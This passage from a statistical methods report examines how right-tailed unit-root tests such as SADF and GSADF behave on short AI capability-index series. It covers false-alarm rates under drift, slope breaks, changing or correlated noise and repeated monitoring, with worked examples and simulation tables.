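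The standard cutoff of −0.08 already allows for the bias, so an analyst who corrects the estimate but keeps that cutoff adjusts for the bias twice.

A confidence interval for the root would be more informative than a failure to reject alone. It might show that the data are compatible with both steady growth and 5% growth a month. The usual formula does not work near a unit root, because the theory behind it changes abruptly when ρ equals 1. *Confidence intervals for the largest autoregressive root in macroeconomic time series* avoids this problem by writing the root as 1 + c/T, where c is a fixed number. With 36 observations, a c of 1.8 corresponds to a root of 1.05. The theory then treats roots slightly below and slightly above 1 in the same way.

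### Choosing the number of lags

An analyst must also choose how many earlier changes, or lags, to include in the augmented regression. Including too few can leave short-run momentum in the errors, but each added lag uses up data. Researchers often choose the number based on the data, which can make the test very unreliable in short windows.

Phillips and colleagues measured this problem in their 2013 working paper by simulating series with a unit root and almost no drift. They compared four ways to set the number of lags: using none, using three, choosing by the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), and choosing by significance tests. The BIC is a formula that penalizes each additional lag. The significance tests start with up to 12 lags and drop the longest until the longest remaining lag is statistically significant.

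The table gives the share of series on which each test raised a false alarm, with a nominal rate of 5% and a minimum window of 40 observations.

| Observations | No lags, SADF / GSADF | Three lags, SADF / GSADF | BIC, SADF / GSADF | Significance tests, SADF / GSADF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.043 / 0.048 | 0.008 / 0.021 | 0.040 / 0.064 | 0.115 / 0.378 |
| 200 | 0.038 / 0.044 | 0.007 / 0.024 | 0.050 / 0.105 | 0.116 / 0.557 |
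| 400 | 0.034 / 0.059 | 0.007 / 0.037 | 0.056 / 0.131 | 0.137 / 0.790 |

With significance tests, the GSADF raises a false alarm on 38% of series with 100 observations and on 79% of those with 400. In the shortest windows, the regressions estimate up to 14 coefficients from at most 40 observations, so some fit noise very closely and produce extreme t-ratios. One such window is enough to make the GSADF reject. More data makes the problem worse because the number of windows rises from 1,891 with 100 observations to 65,341 with 400.

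Using significance tests to choose the number of lags also reduced power. With 200 observations and the yearly bubble settings, the GSADF test detected bubbles in 66% of series, compared with 79% when the regression had no lags.

Phillips and colleagues recommend a small fixed number of lags, which makes false alarms rarer than the nominal 5%. Even a few lags are difficult to use with AI data, because an 11-month window contains only ten changes, and three lags leave seven usable rows to estimate five coefficients. Such a window can probably support one lag at most.

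The choice of lags can also change the result for a real series. *Specification Sensitivities in Right-Tailed Unit Root Testing for Financial Bubbles* (Shi, Phillips and Yu, 2011), an earlier version of the 2014 paper, used significance tests to choose lags for the same 438 months of Nasdaq data. It got an SADF of 1.90, just below its 5% critical value of 1.97. The 2014 version used the BIC and got 2.56, well above its critical value of 1.54. The minimum window also changed slightly, from 40 months to a tenth of the sample, but the lag rule probably accounts for most of the difference.

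### Simulating the critical values

With 100 observations and a minimum window of 40, the 5% critical value for the SADF in these papers is 1.05 with no lags and almost no drift. It rises to 1.77 if the analyst chooses lags with significance tests, and to 3.25 if the drift is also as large as the standard deviation of the shocks. A critical value therefore applies only to the exact procedure and kind of series used to compute it.

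Shi and colleagues recommend simulated critical values instead of long-series ones for samples of up to 400 observations. They simulated the single ADF statistic for series of 40, 80, 200 and 400 observations, under both weak and strong drift, and plotted how its distribution approaches the long-series limit. They did not report false-alarm rates for 40 observations, and their SADF tables start at 100.

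An analyst with 36 months of scores would therefore have to run new simulations. Caspi, in *Rtadf*, provides software that simulates critical values for the exact sample size, for both the SADF and the GSADF. For a capability index, the simulated series also need realistic drift. A sensible procedure would be:

1. Estimate the average monthly gain and the standard deviation of the monthly changes, using only data from before the period under suspicion.
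2. Simulate several thousand series of the same length, with that drift and noise and no explosive episode.
3. Run the same test on each series, with the same constant, lags and minimum window, and find the value that 5% of the statistics exceed.
4. Repeat with the drift two standard errors higher and two standard errors lower, and use the highest of the three critical values.

The first step matters because a real takeoff would raise both the average gain and its apparent variability. An analyst who included the takeoff months in the estimates would simulate part of the takeoff as normal growth. But leaving them out shortens the baseline. Dropping the last ten months of a 36-month record leaves 26 and raises the standard error of the average monthly gain in the illustrative index from 0.25 to 0.29 points.

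## A series whose slope changes once

A capability index can rise at one steady pace and then at a faster steady pace, as Epoch's index seems to have done in 2024. Right-tailed tests often reject the unit root in such a series, even though a single change in slope is neither an explosive root nor the onset of a takeoff.

### The regression step by step

The invented series 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 8, 10, 12 shows the problem without any noise. It gains 1 point in each of the first four steps and 2 points in each of the last four. The Dickey-Fuller regression pairs each change with the level from which it began:

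| Level before | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual change | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Fitted change | 0.95 | 1.08 | 1.21 | 1.34 | 1.47 | 1.73 | 1.98 | 2.24 |
| Error | 0.05 | −0.08 | −0.21 | −0.34 | 0.53 | 0.27 | 0.02 | −0.24 |

The fitted line comes from these calculations:

1. The average level is 4.25 and the average change is 1.5.
2. Multiply each level's distance from 4.25 by the matching change's distance from 1.5. The products add up to 11.
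3. The squared distances of the levels from 4.25 add up to 85.5, so β is 11/85.5, or 0.129. The constant is 1.5 − 0.129 × 4.25, or 0.95.
4. The squared errors add up to 0.585. Dividing by 6, which is eight observations minus two estimated coefficients, gives 0.0975, whose square root is 0.312.
5. The standard error of β is 0.312/√85.5, or 0.034. The t-ratio is β divided by its unrounded standard error, which gives 3.81.

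A t-ratio of 3.81 is far above the standard cutoff of −0.08 and also above 2.62, the SADF cutoff for very strong drift. Both cutoffs are for much longer series, so an analyst would have to simulate a new one for eight observations. As a rough guide, the t-ratio of a short, steadily rising series with noise follows Student's t distribution. With six degrees of freedom, the 5% critical value is 1.94, and fewer than one such series in 200 would exceed 3.81.

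The regression rejects because the level is its only explanatory variable for the size of a step. The small steps all came early, when the level was low, and the large ones came late, when it was high, so a rule that steps grow with the level fits quite well, even though the date of the change explains the steps perfectly. The errors fall steadily, jump to 0.53 at the first large step, and then fall again. This pattern is a hint of the change in slope, but with realistic noise nobody could see it in eight observations.

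Running the regression on growing samples, as the SADF does, shows how quickly the false alarm appears and how long it lasts:

| Steps at the new pace | β | t-ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 1.73 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 3.06 |
| 3 | 0.16 | 3.65 |
| 4 | 0.13 | 3.81 |
| 5 | 0.10 | 3.82 |
| 20 | 0.02 | 3.57 |

The t-ratio is still 3.57 after 20 steps at a constant pace. But the estimate of β falls toward zero, whereas it would settle at a positive value if the series had an explosive root throughout. So an analyst should look at β as well as the t-ratio, although the estimate falls too slowly to help with an early warning.

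### How often a change of slope raises a false alarm

Sollis (2016), in *Fixed and Recursive Right-Tailed Dickey–Fuller Tests in the Presence of a Break*, studied series that have a unit root throughout but whose drift changes at some point. Both the single full-sample regression and the recursive tests can reject too often on such series.

A drift that varies around a fixed average can also cause false alarms. Caravello, Psaradakis and Sola (2023), in *Rational Bubbles*, simulated share prices with no bubble, in which the growth rate of dividends varies around a fixed average and investors price the shares accordingly. With 100 observations and a nominal rate of 5%, the SADF rejects on 8% of the series and the GSADF on 10%. With 800 observations, both reject on about 26%. In these simulations, less than half of any departure from average growth carries over to the next month, so a permanent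 change of slope is a much larger disturbance.

For a capability index, the false-alarm rate depends on how much the slope changes and how long ago it changed. The table below gives rough calculations for the illustrative index from the previous section, which gains 1.2 points a month with shocks of 1.5 points. The test is a single regression on 36 months of data, with a critical value that gives a 5% false-alarm rate if the slope never changes.

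| Months since the change | Pace rises by half | Pace doubles |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | about 13% | about 28% |
| 10 | about 22% | about 55% |
| 18 | about 27% | about 65% |

Simulating the critical value with the right drift therefore corrects only for steady growth. The test still raises an alarm more than half the time once growth has run at twice its earlier pace for ten months.

The test is less likely to detect a takeoff than a one-time doubling of the slope that began equally long ago. In the earlier example, where gains grow by 10% a month, the chance of an alarm after ten months was about 45%. A one-time doubling has its full effect from the first month, while the takeoff starts slowly and averages only 2.1 points a month over that period. An alarm is therefore decent evidence that progress has become faster, but very weak evidence that it will keep getting faster.

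### Estimating the break first

The obvious remedy is to allow for a change of slope in the regression. *A statistical analysis of time trends in atmospheric ethane* (2019) uses a trend with one bend, which in slightly different notation is:

yₜ = a + bt + d × max(0, t − T₁) + noise

The slope is b up to date T₁ and b + d afterward, and the line has no jump at the bend. The worked series follows this formula exactly, with a = 0, b = 1, d = 1 and T₁ = 4. In a regression of changes, a dummy variable that equals 0 before the bend and 1 after it represents the change in slope. When the dummy is correctly dated, β is exactly 0 and the false alarm disappears.

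An analyst has to estimate T₁, though, and Skrobotov notes that the solutions Sollis discusses depend on doing this first. Small errors in the date bring much of the problem back. In the worked series, the t-ratio is 1.7 if the dummy starts one step early and 2.5 if it starts two steps early. It is 1.4 if the dummy starts one step late and 3.0 if two steps late.

Kim, Leybourne and Newbold (1999), in *Spurious rejections by Perron tests*, found something similar in left-tailed tests, which are used to detect shocks that fade. A misplaced break dummy or a missed second break can produce false rejections for a wider range of true break dates than ignoring breaks does. AI data carry this risk because new training methods could change the pace of progress more than once in three years.

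The usual way to estimate the date of the change is to try every candidate date and keep the one that gives the smallest sum of squared errors. *Break date estimation for models with deterministic structural change* (Harvey and Leybourne, 2013) deals with the case where an analyst doesn't know whether shocks fade or accumulate. Even an analyst who knew this couldn't get a useful date from the illustrative index, because it is too noisy. By the standard large-sample formula, the 95% interval after a doubling of pace would extend about 17 months in each direction, covering nearly the whole 36-month record.

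The dummy also removes much of the evidence for a real takeoff. Suppose gains grow by 10% a month for the last ten months of the record, and the analyst places a dummy exactly at the onset. The dummy absorbs the higher average gain during the takeoff, so β captures only the growth within those ten months. The 26 steady months before the takeoff also pull the estimate of β toward zero.

| Regression | Expected rise in the t-ratio | Chance of an alarm |
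|---|---|---|
| All 36 months, no dummy | 1.6 | about 45% |
| All 36 months, dummy at onset | 0.4 | about 11% |
| Only the ten months after onset | 1.2 | about 33% |

These calculations are also rough, and they assume a correct critical value and a known onset. They suggest that an analyst who suspects a break should test the months after it separately instead of adding a dummy to the full record. The separate test still misses two takeoffs in three at ten months.

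Adding a time trend to the regression is no better. In the worked series, it lowers the t-ratio from 3.81 to −0.49, but it also lowers the 5% critical value, to about −0.9 in long series, so the result could still count as a rejection.

Other tests avoid estimating break dates. Harvey, Leybourne and colleagues (2025), in *Unit Root Tests for Explosive Financial Bubbles*, studied series that jump to a new level without changing slope. With 100 observations and 20 jumps, each five times the standard deviation of the shocks and mostly upward, the GSADF rejected on 24% of series at a nominal 5%. Harvey and colleagues note that dummies work well only for a few large, obvious jumps that are far apart. They recommend replacing each change with its sign, +1 or −1, and testing the running total of the signs, so that a large jump counts no more than a small one. The version that also subtracts the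 average sign to date rejected on only 7% of the same series.

This approach would not work on a frontier series, which never falls. If every step is a new record, every sign is +1, whether the steps are 1, 1, 2, 2 or grow without limit. The basic version would find explosive growth in all of them, and the version that subtracts the average would reduce them all to zeros. In monthly data, where many changes are zero, the total would be the number of months with a new record, regardless of how large the gains were.

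### A bent line or an explosive path

Another remedy is to fit both kinds of model and compare them, but comparing only how closely they fit favors the more flexible model. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) fits S-curves, which level off, to METR's results, and they fit more closely than METR's exponential curve. The paper states that this comparison is not rigorous, because its model has more parameters.

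An information criterion such as the BIC corrects for this with its penalty. Tao and Yu (2017), in *Model Selection for Explosive Models*, give the general form:

IC = log(σ̂²) + kp/n

Here σ̂² is the average squared error, k is the number of estimated parameters, and n is the number of observations. The penalty weight p is 2 for the Akaike information criterion (AIC) and log n for the BIC. The preferred model is the one with the lowest value.

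The noise-free series cannot test this, because a model with one break fits it perfectly. A fairer example adds 0.3 to half the steps and subtracts 0.3 from the rest, which makes them 1.3, 0.7, 0.7, 1.3, 1.7, 2.3, 2.3 and 1.7. The next table counts the break date as one parameter.

| Model | Parameters | Sum of squared errors | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit root, constant drift | 1 | 2.72 | −0.82 |
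| Explosive root throughout | 2 | 1.42 | −1.21 |
| Unit root, drift changes once | 3 | 0.72 | −1.63 |
| Steady drift, then explosive | 4 | 0.72 | −1.37 |

The BIC correctly selects the model with a single change of drift. If the analyst had compared only the first two models, it would have selected the explosive one by a wide margin. The BIC can select only from the models being compared, and Tao and Yu study the choice between a unit root and an explosive root over the whole sample. For AI data, the comparison that matters is between the last two rows.

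Those two models give almost the same path at first. Suppose the pace has just doubled from 1 to 2 points a step. It may then stay at 2, or each later step may be 20% larger than the one before. The last two columns assume shocks with a standard deviation of 1, 36 observations and a known break date.

| Steps since the break | Gain at a constant pace | Gain with growing steps | Difference in standard errors | Chance that the BIC picks growing steps when they are real |
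|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 4.4 | 0.3 | about 5% |
| 4 | 8 | 10.7 | 1.1 | about 21% |
| 6 | 12 | 19.9 | 2.5 | about 73% |
| 8 | 16 | 33.0 | 4.8 | over 99% |

The difference in standard errors measures how clearly the steps are growing, because both models can fit a faster average pace. After four steps, the BIC would choose the bent line about four times in five. The BIC becomes fairly reliable after six steps, when the latest step is 5 points, five times the original pace. The AIC has a lighter penalty and would detect the growth 37% of the time after four steps, but it would also wrongly indicate growing steps about 8% of the time when the pace is constant, compared with 3% for the BIC.

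Tao and Yu's theory is consistent with this. Suppose the root is 1 + c/n, where c is fixed and n is the length of the series. As n grows, the BIC eventually selects the unit root every time, wrongly, while the AIC keeps some chance of selecting the explosive model. If the root approaches 1 more slowly than that, both criteria eventually select the explosive model. These results describe ever-longer series, so they are of limited help with a 36-month record, where a root of 1.05 could belong to either group.

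The BIC can also find too many breaks when errors are correlated over time, as it tended to do in simulations for *Estimating breakpoints between climate states in the Cenozoic Era* (2024). *Rethinking Nonstationarity in Time Series* (2025) gives the same warning about both the AIC and the BIC. On a capability index, this bias could make a takeoff look like several separate increases in pace.

Tests for a break have the opposite weakness to explosive-root tests. Vera-Valdés (2026) proves in *Detecting acceleration in global mean temperature using supralinear trends* that if a trend curves upward smoothly, a break test will eventually reject a constant slope and report a break date, even though the slope didn't change abruptly then. The December 2025 break that Jaffe and Sherburn found in how efficiently models design experiments could therefore be part of a smooth acceleration.

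Even long records may not reveal the shape of a curve. Vera-Valdés used 672 months of global temperatures, from 1970 to 2025, and found significant acceleration in all five major datasets after accounting for El Niño and the solar cycle. One model also estimated the exponent of the curve, where 2 means a quadratic. In four datasets the estimate was between 3.4 and 4.7, with standard errors of 1.7 to 2.2, and in the fifth it reached the maximum allowed value of 10. So there is little chance of distinguishing a single change in slope from a continuous curve with only three years of AI scores.

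### Whether a lasting doubling deserves an alarm

A false alarm of this kind is arguably a minor mistake, because policymakers would surely want to know that the slope had increased. If an index that gains 14 points a year starts to gain 28, a capability level that seemed two years away is only one year away. Anyone preparing safeguards for that level has lost half the available time, even if the pace never rises again.

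That is a good reason to have an alarm for faster progress, but not to use an explosive-root test for it. A simpler test compares the average monthly gain before and after a given date. In the illustrative index, a doubling of the slope ten months ago raises the average gain by 1.2 points with a standard error of 0.56. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the simpler test has about a 69% chance of detecting this, compared with 55% for the explosive-root regression. For the takeoff with gains growing by 10% a month, the chances are 49% for the simpler test and 45% for the explosive-root test. These figures assume the analyst chose the date in advance.

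The two events also call for different responses. After a one-time doubling of the pace, planners can revise their schedule once, and the new one will stay accurate. In a takeoff, the new schedule would soon be too slow. Analysts should therefore treat an alarm based on average gains as evidence only that the pace has risen. If governments and companies treated every such alarm as a takeoff, they would take emergency measures against what may be a faster but steady rate of progress.

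## A series whose noise changes or is correlated

The examples so far assume that shocks keep the same typical size and that each is unrelated to the one before. If the shocks grow partway through a series, or if shocks of the same sign tend to follow one another, a right-tailed test can reject the unit root even though the series is not explosive and its slope never changes.

### How larger shocks imitate explosive growth

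The two invented series below go up and down in the same order. Only the size of the last three steps differs.

| Series | Path | β | t-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every step is 1 point | 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 2, 3 | −0.50 | −1.0 |
| The last three steps are 4 points | 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 4, 8, 12 | 0.43 | 1.7 |

The run at the end is weak evidence of anything, since three coin tosses land the same way one time in four. But the larger steps carry the second series far outside its earlier range, and those few points then determine the slope. The regression also estimates one noise level from all nine steps, including the quiet ones, so the standard error is too small for the noisy stretch. A run of three 4-point falls would also give a positive t-ratio, 2.1.

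*Tests for Explosive Financial Bubbles in the Presence of Non-stationary Volatility* (Harvey, Leybourne and colleagues, 2015) measures how often this happens. The paper simulates unit-root series with 200 observations and no drift, in which the typical size of the shocks follows one of several patterns, and runs the SADF test on them at a nominal 5% level. The table shows the share of series that raised a false alarm, with the standard critical value and with the paper's correction, the wild bootstrap.

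| How the noise rises | Noise triples, standard / corrected | Noise rises sixfold, standard / corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Jumps 30% of the way through | 0.387 / 0.064 | 0.616 / 0.078 |
| Jumps halfway through | 0.372 / 0.065 | 0.615 / 0.074 |
| Jumps 70% of the way through | 0.299 / 0.063 | 0.571 / 0.079 |
| Rises for the middle fifth only | 0.291 / 0.068 | 0.530 / 0.077 |
| Moves smoothly to the new level around the midpoint | 0.367 / 0.063 | 0.620 / 0.075 |
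| Climbs in a straight line throughout | 0.224 / 0.048 | 0.389 / 0.052 |

When the noise shrank instead, the standard test rejected on fewer than 5% of series. The threefold case is realistic for shares, since earlier studies found that the variance of some stock indices differed about tenfold between periods, so the size of a typical shock differed about threefold.

On a monthly capability index, the noise would change if records became more frequent. Suppose each record adds 3 points. If a record comes in one month out of ten on average, the monthly gain has a mean of 0.3 points and a standard deviation of 0.9. If a record comes every second month on average, both are 1.5 points. Because the mean rises fivefold, the change of slope would probably cause more false alarms than the extra noise. Noise could increase much more in a measure whose error is proportional to its level, as may be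 true of time horizons in minutes.

### The wild bootstrap

The correction computes a critical value from artificial series that are noisy in the same places as the real one:

1. Multiply each observed change by its own random draw from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
2. Add up the results, starting from zero, to get an artificial series.
3. Compute the SADF of the artificial series, with the same minimum window.
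4. Repeat many times. The 5% critical value is the level that 5% of the artificial statistics exceed.

In the second series above, draws of −0.9, 0.2 and 1.5 would turn the last three changes, each of 4, into −3.6, 0.8 and 6.0. Large changes stay large on average and occur on the same dates, but their direction becomes random, which removes any explosive pattern.

The correction makes a large difference on real data. Harvey and colleagues tested 168 months of inflation-adjusted prices, from 2000 to 2013, for two types of crude oil, three precious metals, aluminium and copper. At the 5% level, the standard test found explosive behavior in six of the seven series, while the wild bootstrap found it only in copper. For gold, the bootstrap raised the p-value, the chance of a statistic at least this high without a bubble, from 0.003 to 0.095.

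Correcting the false-alarm rate doesn't restore the power lost when the noise increases. With a root of 1.04 for 40 of the 200 observations, the wild bootstrap detects 62% of episodes if the noise is constant, 46% if it triples halfway through the series, and 31% if it rises sixfold. The original SADF does no better when its critical value is set to give the same false-alarm rate, so the loss comes from the noise, not the bootstrap.

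A real takeoff also produces large changes, and the bootstrap treats them as noise, which raises the critical value. Harvey and colleagues prove that the test still detects the episode in long series, because the real statistic grows exponentially while the statistics from the artificial series grow only with the square root of the sample size. This result gives little assurance ten months into a takeoff, when the series is still short. They also tried removing a fitted bubble from the changes before running the bootstrap, but this made almost no difference to power with 200 observations.

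The wild bootstrap does not correct for drift. Its random draws average zero, so the artificial series have no drift even when the real series does. For the illustrative index that gains 1.2 points a month with shocks of 1.5, the artificial series would have shocks of about 1.9. In a single regression, the critical value would stay close to the standard −0.08, and the false-alarm rate on 36 months would stay at about 40%.

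A possible repair is to subtract the average monthly gain from each change before multiplying, and to add it back at every step of the artificial series. The average would have to come from the months before the suspected takeoff, as in the simulation procedure for steadily rising series. An analyst would need to check the false-alarm rate of this version by simulation, because the published results are for series without drift.

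Frontier series pose a further problem for the plain wild bootstrap, which multiplies each change by a random draw. Of the ECI frontier's 39 monthly changes, 22 are zero and stay zero, so only 17 vary between simulated series. The bootstrap turns about half of those 17 into falls, which a frontier series cannot have.

### Other tests for changing noise

The sign-based tests described earlier ignore the size of shocks. They fail on frontier series, and they also discard most of the evidence on any series that usually rises. If shocks follow a bell curve, the illustrative index rises in about eight months out of ten. If its gains then grow by 10% a month, it rises in about nine of the next ten. The monthly gain more than doubles over that period, but the only evidence available to a sign-based test would be one extra rise.

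Weighted tests give noisy periods less influence. Harvey, Leybourne and Zu (2018), in *Testing explosive bubbles with time-varying volatility*, proposed a version that divides each change, and the level before it, by an estimate of the noise at that date. The estimate comes from the squares of nearby changes, so explosive growth can look like noise and receive less weight. Skrobotov notes that this test sometimes loses power as the bubble gets stronger. Harvey, Leybourne and Zu therefore combine it with the ordinary SADF test and reject the null hypothesis if either statistic is high enough.

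*Time-Transformed Test for Bubbles under Non-stationary Volatility* (Kurozumi, Skrobotov and Tsarev, 2020) describes a test that samples the series more often where it is noisy and less often where it is quiet, so that each interval contains the same amount of variance. If the standard deviation of the noise triples halfway through, the second half contains 90% of the total variance, so 90 of 100 resampled points come from that half, with some observations used more than once. After this resampling, the standard critical values apply without a bootstrap.

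Kurozumi and colleagues compared these methods on series with 100 observations. The bubble has a root of 1.06 for 20 steps, and any increase in noise comes halfway through it. Each cell gives the false-alarm rate without a bubble, then the power with one.

| Test | Constant noise | Noise triples | Noise rises sixfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard SADF | 0.02 / 0.42 | 0.28 / 0.59 | 0.54 / 0.72 |
| Wild bootstrap | 0.03 / 0.42 | 0.06 / 0.30 | 0.08 / 0.22 |
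| Weighted test combined with wild bootstrap | 0.06 / 0.48 | 0.08 / 0.33 | 0.10 / 0.25 |
| Signs only | 0.04 / 0.30 | 0.04 / 0.17 | 0.05 / 0.15 |
| Time-transformed | 0.05 / 0.44 | 0.05 / 0.24 | 0.05 / 0.11 |

The standard test's high power in the last two columns is misleading, because the test would reject on many of those series even without a bubble. After a large increase in noise, the corrected tests all detect less than a third of the bubbles, except the weighted combination, which detects 33% when the noise triples.

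The ranking of the tests changes if the noise falls. When the noise drops to a sixth of its earlier size before a bubble with a root of 1.04, the sign-based test detects 60% of episodes and the wild bootstrap detects 12%. The sign-based test does better because, with so little noise, even a weak upward pull determines the direction of most changes.

The weighted and time-transformed tests have a more serious drawback for AI data, which is that they make steady growth look explosive. This happens because both subtract the first value from the series instead of including a constant in the regression. By a rough calculation, the time-transformed statistic for the illustrative index would be between 3 and 4 after 36 months. One of the published 5% critical values is 2.63, so steady progress would usually raise an alarm.

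For series without strong drift, the time-transformed test can be a useful check. Kurozumi and colleagues applied it to daily prices of the 12 largest cryptocurrencies in 2019 and early 2020. The standard SADF test gave p-values below 0.1 for nine of them, but the time-transformed test did so only for Bitcoin and Cardano.

*A New Heteroskedasticity-Robust Test for Explosive Bubbles* (Harvey, Leybourne and colleagues, 2024) proposes removing estimated changes in volatility from the data before testing. These estimates are poor in short series. If an analyst splits 36 months into halves with equal noise, the two estimated standard deviations can easily differ by a factor of 1.6 by chance.

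### Shocks that come in runs

Shocks can also be correlated, so that one large gain tends to follow another. Runs of gains then last longer than they would if the shocks were independent, and at least one window in the search is likely to contain a run that looks explosive.

In *Testing for Explosive Bubbles in the Presence of Autocorrelated Innovations*, Pedersen and Schütte (2017) simulated unit-root series with several kinds of correlation. The table gives false-alarm rates at a nominal 5% level for series of 100 observations. The last column gives the rates with a correction called the sieve bootstrap.

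| Correlation between shocks | No lags, SADF / GSADF | One lag, SADF / GSADF | Sieve bootstrap, SADF / GSADF |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 / 0.05 | 0.06 / 0.09 | 0.05 / 0.05 |
| 30% of each shock recurs at the next step only | 0.16 / 0.20 | 0.06 / 0.10 | 0.06 / 0.05 |
| 80% of each shock recurs at the next step only | 0.28 / 0.36 | 0.03 / 0.06 | 0.05 / 0.05 |
| Half of each shock carries over at every step | 0.42 / 0.60 | 0.10 / 0.20 | 0.06 / 0.05 |
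| 80% of each shock carries over at every step | 0.76 / 0.97 | 0.17 / 0.47 | 0.05 / 0.06 |

One lag is the correct choice in the last two rows, yet the GSADF still rejects far too often. Choosing the number of lags with the BIC raises the false-alarm rate further. If the regression has no lags, more data doesn't help. When half of each shock carries over, the GSADF's false-alarm rate rises from 60% with 100 observations to 96% with 1,600.

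These results weaken the evidence from the S&P 500. About 28% of each shock to the monthly change in its price-dividend ratio recurs a month later. In a simulated series of similar length and correlation, the GSADF test without lags raises a false alarm 36% of the time. Phillips and colleagues used no lags in their main test, although their result also held in a check with three lags. Pedersen and Schütte suggest that correlation may explain some of the episodes the test flagged while the ratio was falling.

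Drawing straight lines between records, as Epoch AI tried, can create the same problem. If records come two months apart, both months on each line have the same gain, and the correlation between neighboring changes is about 0.5. The row in which 80% of each shock recurs once has almost the same correlation. A single lag fixes that case, but records with irregular gaps would produce a more complicated pattern.

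The sieve bootstrap copies the correlation into its artificial series:

1. Run the ADF regression on the whole series, using the BIC to choose the number of lags. Keep the lag coefficients and the residuals, which are the parts of the changes that the regression does not explain.
2. Draw residuals at random, with replacement, after subtracting their average.
3. Use the lag coefficients to turn these draws into correlated shocks, and add the shocks up.
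4. Compute the test statistic with the same number of lags, repeat, and take the value that 5% of the artificial statistics exceed.

This reduces power only slightly. For 15 steps of explosive growth in 100 uncorrelated observations, the GSADF's detection rate falls from 75% to 70%. If 80% of each shock carries over to the next observation, the sieve version detects 75% of explosive episodes, compared with 35% for the original GSADF with a critical value adjusted to give 5% false alarms.

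Pedersen and Schütte applied the GSADF test to housing data from 17 countries. With BIC-chosen lags, the test detects a bubble in every country, even at the 1% level. The sieve version detects bubbles in nine countries at the 5% level and five at the 1% level. Germany's p-value rises from below 0.001 to 0.25.

The sieve bootstrap shuffles the residuals, so it doesn't preserve the timing of noisy periods. The wild bootstrap preserves that timing but removes the correlation. Skrobotov describes versions that preserve both by randomizing each residual in place and then restoring the correlation. The basic sieve bootstrap also generates series without drift, so for a rising index it needs the same correction as the wild bootstrap.

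It also needs a good estimate of the correlation. With 35 monthly changes, an estimate of 0.5 is compatible with true values from about 0.2 to 0.8, and the table shows how much the false-alarm rate varies over that range. The shortest series in these simulations had 100 observations, so the near-perfect sizes in the last column may not hold for 36. *Double Local-to-Unity* (2025) explains that explosive growth eventually outweighs weak correlation between shocks, but an early warning has to work before then.

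### Long memory

Some series have long memory, which means that the correlation between shocks fades slowly as the time between them grows. For shocks k steps apart, it is roughly proportional to k^(2d−1), where d is between 0 and 0.5. With d at 0.3, the correlation at ten steps is still about 40% of its value at one step. If instead half of each shock carries over at every step, the correlation at ten steps is only 0.2% of its value at one step.

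Including a few lags in the test does not remove correlation that lasts this long. Skrobotov reports that with such correlation the SADF statistic grows without limit, at the rate n^d for a series of n observations, so a long enough series almost always produces a false alarm. With d at 0.3, going from 100 to 1,600 observations would roughly double the statistic.

In *Robust Testing for Explosive Behavior with Strongly Dependent Errors*, Lui, Yu and Phillips replace the usual estimate of the noise with one that allows for lasting correlation, and report stable false-alarm rates. But their critical values depend on d, which measures how slowly the correlation fades and is hard to estimate from a short capability series. With 36 observations, a standard estimator that uses the six lowest frequencies has a standard error of about 0.26, so its 95% interval would be wider than the range from 0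 to 0.5.

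## Testing again after every new model

Most of the false-alarm rates so far are for a test run once. A takeoff alarm would run again after every new model, or at the end of every month, and each run adds another chance of a false alarm. With twelve independent tests, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%.

Monthly tests are highly correlated because each one reuses almost all the data from the one before. On the illustrative index that gains 1.2 points a month, the t-ratios from the first 36 and first 37 months have a correlation of about 0.96, and those from the first 36 and first 47 months still have a correlation of about 0.67. By a rough calculation, twelve monthly tests would raise at least one false alarm about 12% of the time, compared with 46% if the tests were independent. But the chance of at least one false alarm keeps growing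 as testing continues, and it reaches about a quarter after five years.

Overlap also makes false alarms last longer. If one of these tests rejects by chance, the test a month later also rejects about 75% of the time, so several alarms in a row are only slightly better evidence than one.

Using the GSADF does not avoid the problem, because its critical value accounts for every window in the record so far but not for those that later months will add.

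The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% significance level by the number of tests. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026) tried it on tools that check each day whether the data reaching a machine-learning system have changed. Over 30 days in which nothing changed, several tools raised alarms on more than one day. The correction greatly reduced false alarms in the three tools it was applied to, but also made those tools less sensitive.

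On the illustrative index, a Bonferroni correction would make a takeoff much harder to detect. Ten months into a takeoff in which gains grow by 10% a month, a single 5% test has about a 45% chance of raising an alarm. Correcting for twelve tests lowers that chance to about 13%. A cutoff that allows for the overlap between tests would leave it at about 30%.

### Limiting false alarms over two years

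Phillips and Shi (2018), in *Real Time Monitoring of Asset Markets*, use a bootstrap to set one critical value for a whole monitoring period. Their application to the S&P 500 uses a span of 24 months and works as follows:

1. Fit the ADF regression to the full record with β set to zero, and keep the residuals.
2. Build an artificial series from randomly drawn residuals, each multiplied by a draw from a bell curve. The series is just long enough for 24 monthly tests.
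3. Compute the BSADF at each of the 24 dates and keep the largest value.
4. Repeat 999 times. The critical value is the level that 5% of these largest values exceed.

The price-dividend data ran from January 1973 to July 2018. With a minimum window of 47 months, testing could start in November 1976. The method flagged three months in 1986 and 1987, most of the period from late 1996 to early 2001, and the months from October 2008 to February 2009. Its first alarm for the dot-com bubble came in January 1996.

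The 5% limit applies to one span of 24 months, but the monitoring lasted 501 months, or nearly 21 such spans. If the spans were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 66%. The critical value is also too low for the later dates because it comes from artificial series of 70 months. In those series the BSADF is calculated over at most 24 starting points, compared with 501 by July 2018.

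Astill, Taylor and Zu (2026) point out in *Covariate-Augmented CUSUM Bubble Monitoring Procedures* that this bootstrap runs at the end of the monitoring period, although it may be possible to adapt it for real-time use. The residuals used for the January 1996 alarm came from data up to 2018, which nobody had at the time.

The bootstrap needs only enough data for the first window, not a separate calm period. The 40 months of ECI records are long enough for a 12-month window and a 24-month span. But the artificial series have no drift, so steady progress on the index could still raise an alarm. The residuals would also include the 2024 increase in pace.

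### Comparing new results with a calm period

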